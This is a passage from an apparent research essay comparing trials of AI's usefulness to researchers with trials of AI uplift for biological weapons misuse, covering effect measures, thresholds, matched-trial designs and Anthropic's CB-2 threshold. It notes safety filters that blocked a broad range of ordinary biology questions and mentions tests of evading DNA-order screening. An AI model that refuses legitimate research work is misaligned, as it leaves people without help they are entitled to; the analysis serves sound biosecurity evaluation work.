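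These percentages leave out some of what an expert knows, such as which problem to work on and how to handle the materials, so they don't mean that AI turned an English graduate into a virologist. They also depend on how well the experts did. If the experts had scored 40% on the virology test, perhaps with more time per question, AI would have closed only 65% of the gap. The scale is harder still to apply to METR's developers, who were already experts on their projects and got slower with AI.

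The fifth option is to set a threshold and report how close people come to it with AI. Anthropic does this with its limit on critical failures, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose planning misuse trials around a fivefold improvement. A company can use a threshold to decide what to do with a result, but each threshold reflects a separate judgment about a separate task. For an employer, the natural threshold is the cost of the tool. If a subscription costs $200 a month and a programmer costs $100 an hour, the tool pays for itself by saving two hours a month, or just over 1% of working time. A result at twice the threshold would therefore mean saving about 2.5% of working time for this employer but a tenfold improvement in a misuse trial.

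A further problem is that fold increases in ratings depend on where the scale starts. In RAND's exercise, teams using one of the chatbots averaged 3.94 for operational feasibility and internet-only teams averaged 3.06, a ratio of 1.29. The scale ran from 1 to 9. If it had run from 0 to 8, the same judgments would have produced scores of 2.94 and 2.06, a ratio of 1.43.

### Averages and thresholds

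The two kinds of trial differ in a more basic way that no scale can remove. Productivity gains add up across people, so if ten programmers each get 10% more done, their employer gains about as much work as an eleventh programmer would do. Progress toward making a weapon does not add up across people who work separately, so ten of them each getting 10% closer does not produce a weapon.

Harm depends on how many people try and on each person's chance of succeeding. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If five people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.5% to 1%. If 100 people try, it rises from 9.5% to 18%. If 2,000 people try, it rises from 86% to 98%, and the expected number of successes rises from two to four. The risk ratio in a trial would be 2 in every case, because a trial measures the chance per person and not how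 many people would try.

We also cannot learn much from a trial's average gain about the few people near a high threshold. Suppose AI raises everyone's score by 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows how many times more people would pass thresholds of increasing difficulty, if scores follow either a bell curve or the logistic distribution that the conversion formula requires.

| Share who pass without AI | Increase with a bell curve | Increase with a logistic distribution |
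|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2.3% | 2.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.13% | 3.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0.003% | 5.0-fold | 2.1-fold |

With a few dozen volunteers, researchers could not tell which curve fits better, because the two differ mainly in how many people have extreme scores. An employer can ignore the difference because the average gain is the same either way, but the choice of curve changes estimates of the risk of a rare catastrophe more than twofold. The real distribution may fit neither curve, and AI may help the most able people by more or less than the average.

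Paskov and colleagues make the related point that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behavior rather than average effects. The contrast with productivity is only partial. A research institute may care more about one major discovery than about a 10% rise in the number of papers, and an online fraudster profits from an average gain just as an honest business does. Biological misuse is an extreme case because a single success could do most of the harm.

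### Trials that would allow a fair comparison

To compare AI's effect on legitimate and harmful work, researchers would have to hold everything else constant. They could begin by writing pairs of tasks, one benign and one hazard-related, that require similar skills and take about the same time. Both would have to be safe, so the hazard-related task would resemble a step that matters for misuse without producing anything dangerous. A pilot without AI would show whether people succeed equally often at the two tasks.

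The researchers would then randomly assign people to work with AI or with only the internet, and have everyone do both tasks in random order. Because the models, participants and control condition would be the same for both tasks, any difference in uplift beyond what chance could explain would come from the tasks.

The choice of scale would matter much less if the two tasks had equal base rates. In an invented example, 30% of people succeed at each task without AI. With AI, 50% succeed at the benign task and 40% at the hazard-related one. The gains are 20 and 10 percentage points, the risk ratios are 1.7 and 1.3, and the odds ratios are 2.3 and 1.6. AI helped more with the benign task on all three measures.

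Refusals would need separate treatment. A public model may answer a question about an ordinary experiment and refuse a similar one about a dangerous subject, so a comparison using that model would mix its ability with its refusals. Zhang and colleagues mixed the two when they tested models alone on a long virology problem and scored each refusal as zero. A cleaner design would use a helpful-only model for both tasks and add a third arm with the public version. The gap between the two AI arms would then show how much protection the safeguards provide and how much legitimate help they block.

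Such a trial would have to be large because it compares two effects, though it would need fewer people if everyone did both tasks. It would also need several pairs of tasks. With only one pair, the researchers could not tell whether AI is less helpful with hazardous subjects in general or only with that particular task.

The existing laboratory trial had some of these features. Hong and colleagues gave the same participants five tasks with the same models and the same control condition. But they chose all five tasks to represent a single hazardous process, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty and became available at different times. Adding a matched benign process would double the laboratory work, so it would be cheaper to start with written or computer-based tasks.

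Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that several organizations contribute tasks to a shared library, so that each team need not invent its own. One suggested that, before a trial, teams ask subject experts and decision-makers how well each task represents the real activity, and record what a given result would imply. This would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the task unrealistic. Access to the library would need to be restricted, both for security and to keep participants and models from finding the answers online.

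Agreed control conditions matter just as much. Suppose 60% of people succeed at a task with a new model, 40% with a free older chatbot and 20% with only the internet. A team using the internet-only control would report a threefold improvement, while a team using the older chatbot as the control would report a 1.5-fold improvement. Some practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers adopt, where feasible, standard sets of control tools for common settings such as academic research and professional services. Using both an internet-only control and one with existing AI would be better still, because readers could see both ratios.

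Researchers could make existing trials easier to compare by reporting a few more numbers, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. For a pass-or-fail task, Cochrane can calculate every common measure from the number of people who succeeded and failed in each arm. For scores, it needs the average, the standard deviation and the number of people in each arm. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, for example, can't be converted to a standardized difference without knowing how widely the scores varied. For trials with several steps, researchers should also report how many people completed each combination of steps, because the separate success rates don't show whether the same people kept succeeding.

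## Does a result about usefulness tell us anything about misuse?

A result about usefulness is weak evidence about misuse. The same abilities help with both research and misuse, so a model that gets much better at ordinary biology has probably become more dangerous. How much more depends on who the attackers are, what holds them back and whether safeguards stop them, and productivity trials measure none of these. No published pair of results shows that a model is useful to researchers without being dangerous.

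### What the inference assumes

Anyone who argues from a model's usefulness to its danger relies on four premises:

1. The abilities that make the model useful for legitimate work also help with steps toward a weapon.
2. Attackers gain about as much from the model as the people in the trial did.
3. The obstacles that AI removes for researchers also hold attackers back.
4. Attackers can get the same help from the model, despite its safeguards.

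An argument that a model is safe because it isn't very useful needs similar premises. In METR's first trial, AI slowed down programmers who knew their projects extremely well. That result provides almost no evidence about whether the same models could have helped a beginner in a laboratory.

Inferring usefulness from a misuse trial requires far fewer assumptions than the reverse, and none about attackers. If novices grow cells more successfully with AI, then AI is useful to beginners who want to grow cells, whatever their reasons.

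### The case that both kinds of trial measure the same thing

The strongest reason to infer something about misuse from usefulness is that both can involve the same laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues chose growing cells, assembling DNA and measuring RNA because together they resemble the work of building a virus, but a student joining an ordinary biology laboratory might have to learn all of them too. The trial produced only one set of results, so the estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 applies to AI's usefulness to beginners as much as to its misuse.

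Anthropic also treats performance on a commercial task as an early indicator of danger, because the task involves designing genetic sequences, which is a step toward many kinds of biological harm, though far from the only one. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers gene therapies, has tested 57 specialists since 2018 on predicting what unfamiliar sequences do and designing better ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 90th percentile of those specialists on prediction.

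Another argument is that models good at one subject tend to be good at others. A senior researcher on the Active Site trial wrote in a post for METR that the trial's lessons apply to many other threats, partly because benchmark scores seem highly correlated across fields. Anthropic relies on a similar pattern when it combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each of about 300 models. If the pattern holds, a large jump in a model's coding ability is a reason to test its ability in biology.

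But these correlations compare models with one another, and newer models are better at nearly everything. The correlations help predict which of two models is stronger, but not how much either one helps a person. The two 2025 trials with biology novices illustrate this. With almost the same models, Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues found none in completing the core laboratory work. The correlations also have exceptions. Mythos Preview outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on most of Anthropic's biology tests but did worse on one about evading the safety checks on DNA orders, a skill with little legitimate use.

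AI also helped much less than forecasters expected in both METR's first trial and Active Site's trial. Perhaps they assumed that people would achieve with a model whatever it can do alone. The shared mistake is a good reason to distrust forecasts of either kind of uplift, but it is poor evidence that the two kinds are correlated. METR's programmers had knowledge of their code that the models lacked, whereas Active Site's novices knew too little to notice bad advice. A better model might fix one of these problems and not the other.

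### Do attackers gain as much as the people in the trials?

Experience affects how much people gain from AI, but the direction seems to differ between fields. In early field experiments with coding assistants, newer programmers gained most, and METR's experts slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more capable help to people with more scientific expertise. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, it observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Its scientific fellows also needed subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

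A possible explanation is that METR's programmers knew their particular project so well that a model's general knowledge of programming added little. A biologist moving into a neighboring field knows enough to check a model's answers but still has gaps in knowledge that the model can fill. If so, a trial of experts working in their own specialty will understate what experts gain outside it, and a trial of beginners may understate it too.

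Most of the evidence for this comes from observations without a control arm. The one randomized test, by Hong and colleagues, found no sign that prior experience of biology (p = 0.27) or of language models (p = 0.12) changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but it included only beginners. Nobody has published a trial that gives the same biology task to novices and trained biologists, each with and without AI.

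### Do the same obstacles hold them back?

Legitimate scientists and attackers both have to do physical work, and the report that Hall describes found that AI helps researchers less at the bench than elsewhere. Because attackers share this need for physical work, slow progress in ordinary laboratories is mildly reassuring about weapons too. Attackers also have to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and no productivity trial includes a comparable task.

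Secrecy could make AI either less or more valuable to attackers. It closes off suppliers and facilities that a chatbot can't replace, but it also cuts attackers off from colleagues, and a chatbot is good at answering the questions they would normally ask a colleague. Hong and colleagues imposed similar isolation in their trial by barring both arms from email, messaging and posting on forums. Their control arm therefore resembles someone working alone in secret more than an ordinary student. AI may be less valuable to ordinary students than the trial suggests, because they can already ask the people around them for help.

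The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. These figures are consistent if beginners account for only part of the risk. Suppose a fraction *s* of the risk comes from people whose chance of success rises fivefold, and the rest doesn't change. The total risk is then (1 − *s*) + 5*s* times what it was, which equals 2 when *s* is 25%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and nobody can check their prediction against events, but they evidently didn't treat a trial's risk ratio as a direct estimate of how much real-world risk would rise.

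### What safeguards change

Productivity trials usually test public models, while many misuse trials test models without safeguards. Safeguards are meant to ensure that a model can be very useful to researchers but of little use to attackers, even if its underlying abilities would help both.

In practice, classifiers can't cleanly separate research from misuse, because they can detect a question's subject but have to infer its purpose. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Anthropic has since relaxed the filters, but a trial showing that Fable 5 helps programmers would still be a poor guide to its value for virologists.

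Safeguards also stop some attackers but not others. In June, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not think such states were making this a priority. A trial of the public version may be the right evidence about misuse by a lone novice, but the version without safeguards is the relevant one for misuse by a state.

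### Anthropic's "significant help"

Anthropic addressed this question in April 2026, when it assessed Mythos Preview. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed CB-2, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic wrote that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such actors "significant help" by "increasing their general productivity". But it said the threshold was meant to mark a major change in what attackers can do, like the one they would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert, rather than this kind of general help.

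There is a good case for the distinction. Search engines and spreadsheets also make an attacker more productive, so a threshold that any productivity gain could cross would not help anyone make decisions. Productivity also differs from ability, since writing reports twice as fast won't help a team finish if it lacks an essential skill.

Anthropic (2026) had made a similar distinction for AI research five days earlier. After readers pointed out that its policy on AI speeding up AI development could refer to doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress, it clarified that it meant progress. In a survey, its technical employees estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It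 thought a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, then by these estimates a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

The argument against the distinction is that speed can make an attack more likely to succeed. In an invented example, a capable team needs 24 months to develop a weapon, including six for reading, planning and analysis, and has a 5% chance of being caught each month. Its chance of finishing before it is caught is 29%. If AI makes the desk work four times as fast, the project takes 19.5 months and that chance rises to 37%. The risk from this team has gone up by about a quarter, even though it already had the skills it needed. A faster team can also make more failed attempts before its money runs out.

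Anthropic's documents support this argument. In April, Anthropic was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up attackers who already had the expertise. Experts who worked with the model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. By June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, yet it placed the model below CB-2. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and it lists weapons development among the fields of concern. However, Anthropic's evaluations under that threshold currently cover only AI research.

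The revised CB-2 wording, introduced in May, is much clearer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the test is whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use the model to do what would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the team had only AI models no better than those of 2023. The revision narrows the kind of help that counts but broadens the range of harm. It covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the April wording required far greater damage.

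Anthropic is right that general productivity makes a bad threshold for this purpose. It would be a mistake to assume that a model below its threshold adds little risk, and in June Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It still lacks a measurement of how much faster expert teams work with the model than without it. It could estimate this using a safe task and a control arm, and report the result separately from its judgment about substitution.

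The June decision also shows when a result about usefulness can be informative about misuse. Anthropic's strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from teams doing legitimate work, defending a crop against disease. This is compatible with the April statement because the exercise tested whether the model could replace scarce specialists, not whether it saved people time. A productivity trial is better evidence about misuse when it tests for the kind of help that attackers lack.

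### Matching results by model and date

Models change so quickly that the difference between a productivity trial from one year and a misuse trial from another mostly reflects progress in AI. The table matches results from models of the same generation as closely as the published evidence allows.

| Models | Usefulness | Misuse | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Consultants' shoe tasks: quality up 1.3 points out of 10 | OpenAI's biology experts: accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10, not significant | Only roughly, since tasks and scoring differ |
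| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | AI Replication Games: fewer major errors found with AI | OpenAI's GPT-4o trial: pass rates shown only in a chart | No |
| Early to mid-2025 models | METR's first trial: 19% more time | Zhang and colleagues: odds of a correct answer up about fourfold | No, experts were coding and novices were answering biology questions |
| Mid-2025 models | Active Site trial: no significant effect on the core tasks | The same result | Yes, but only for beginners |
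| Mythos Preview | Staff survey: about four times as productive | Protocol trial: fewer critical failures than with the internet only | No, the survey had no control arm |
| Opus 4.6 and a newer model | METR's pilot: 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 | Protocol trial: 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Nearly, but the newer models differ |
| Mythos 5 | Crop-disease exercise | Scenario trial | No, neither had a group without AI |

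The gain from GPT-4 was statistically significant for consultants but not for biologists, and this difference may be due almost entirely to the number of participants. The consultants' trial was larger and could reliably detect an effect less than half as large as OpenAI's trial of biologists could. The two results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was useful but not dangerous. The same model also made consultants less accurate on the brand case, and using that result would lead to the opposite conclusion about its usefulness.

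The comparisons with Opus 4.6 come closest to what is needed, because METR and Anthropic each measured how much a newer model improved on it. If Anthropic had repeated its protocol trial with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, both results would compare Opus 4.6 with the same underlying model. The tasks and participants would still differ, but a difference between the newer models could not explain the gap between the results.

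For Mythos 5, Anthropic has the right kinds of task and similar mixtures of biologists and experienced AI users, but no measured result from teams without the model. It has only graders' estimates of how long the crop-disease work would have taken without it. Anthropic also advertises the model's research ability with an example in which Mythos 5, given only high-level direction from people, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being a hundredth of its size. This is evidence of what the model can do, but it has no control arm either.

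### What would show that a model is useful but not dangerous?

The clearest evidence that a model helps with legitimate work without giving dangerous help with misuse would come from trials of the same model with similar people. In the trial of legitimate work, the whole confidence interval would have to be above the smallest gain worth having. In the misuse trial, run without safeguards, the whole interval would have to be below a danger limit set in advance. Suppose researchers consider a 20% gain worthwhile on legitimate tasks and a 50% gain dangerous on hazard-related ones. Risk ratios with confidence intervals of 1.3 to 1.7 on the legitimate tasks and 0.8 to 1.2 on the hazard-related tasks would meet both conditions.

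The misuse task would also have to be one on which good advice makes a difference. Researchers could check this by adding a third arm in which a human specialist answers questions. If people with the specialist succeed much more often than the control group and people with AI do not, the model is a poor substitute for the specialist. If neither group does better than the control group, the task may be too hard, too easy or limited by something other than advice, and the result is weak evidence about the model.

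A model is more likely to be useful for research but not for biological misuse if the research is outside biology. A model could easily be excellent at programming and weak at laboratory advice. But it would be surprising if a model helped biologists with most of their work and gave no help to someone with bad intentions, because so many of the skills are the same.

A company could instead show that its product is useful but not dangerous because its safeguards work. It would need to compare the public version with the unprotected one on both research and misuse tasks. The public version would have to keep most of the benefit for researchers while giving attackers little more than the internet does, even when they try hard to get around its filters. Zhang and colleagues found that few novices reported trouble with safeguards in 2025, which suggests that the public models of that time might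 have failed this test.

None of the matched results shows either pattern. Mythos Preview comes closest. Anthropic's staff found it very useful, and biologists using it stayed well short of the company's warning level for protocols. But the model did help those biologists, who did significantly better than the control group, and the evidence of its usefulness comes from a survey. In the Active Site trial, the interval was wide enough to include a doubling of success on the core tasks, and the trial didn't establish that AI was useful for those tasks either.

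Researchers could add the missing comparisons without starting again. According to METR's post, most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed, and it is easy to give participants another model once they have been recruited. An arm with the public version would still need enough people to give a precise result, but it could share the laboratory, staff and control group.
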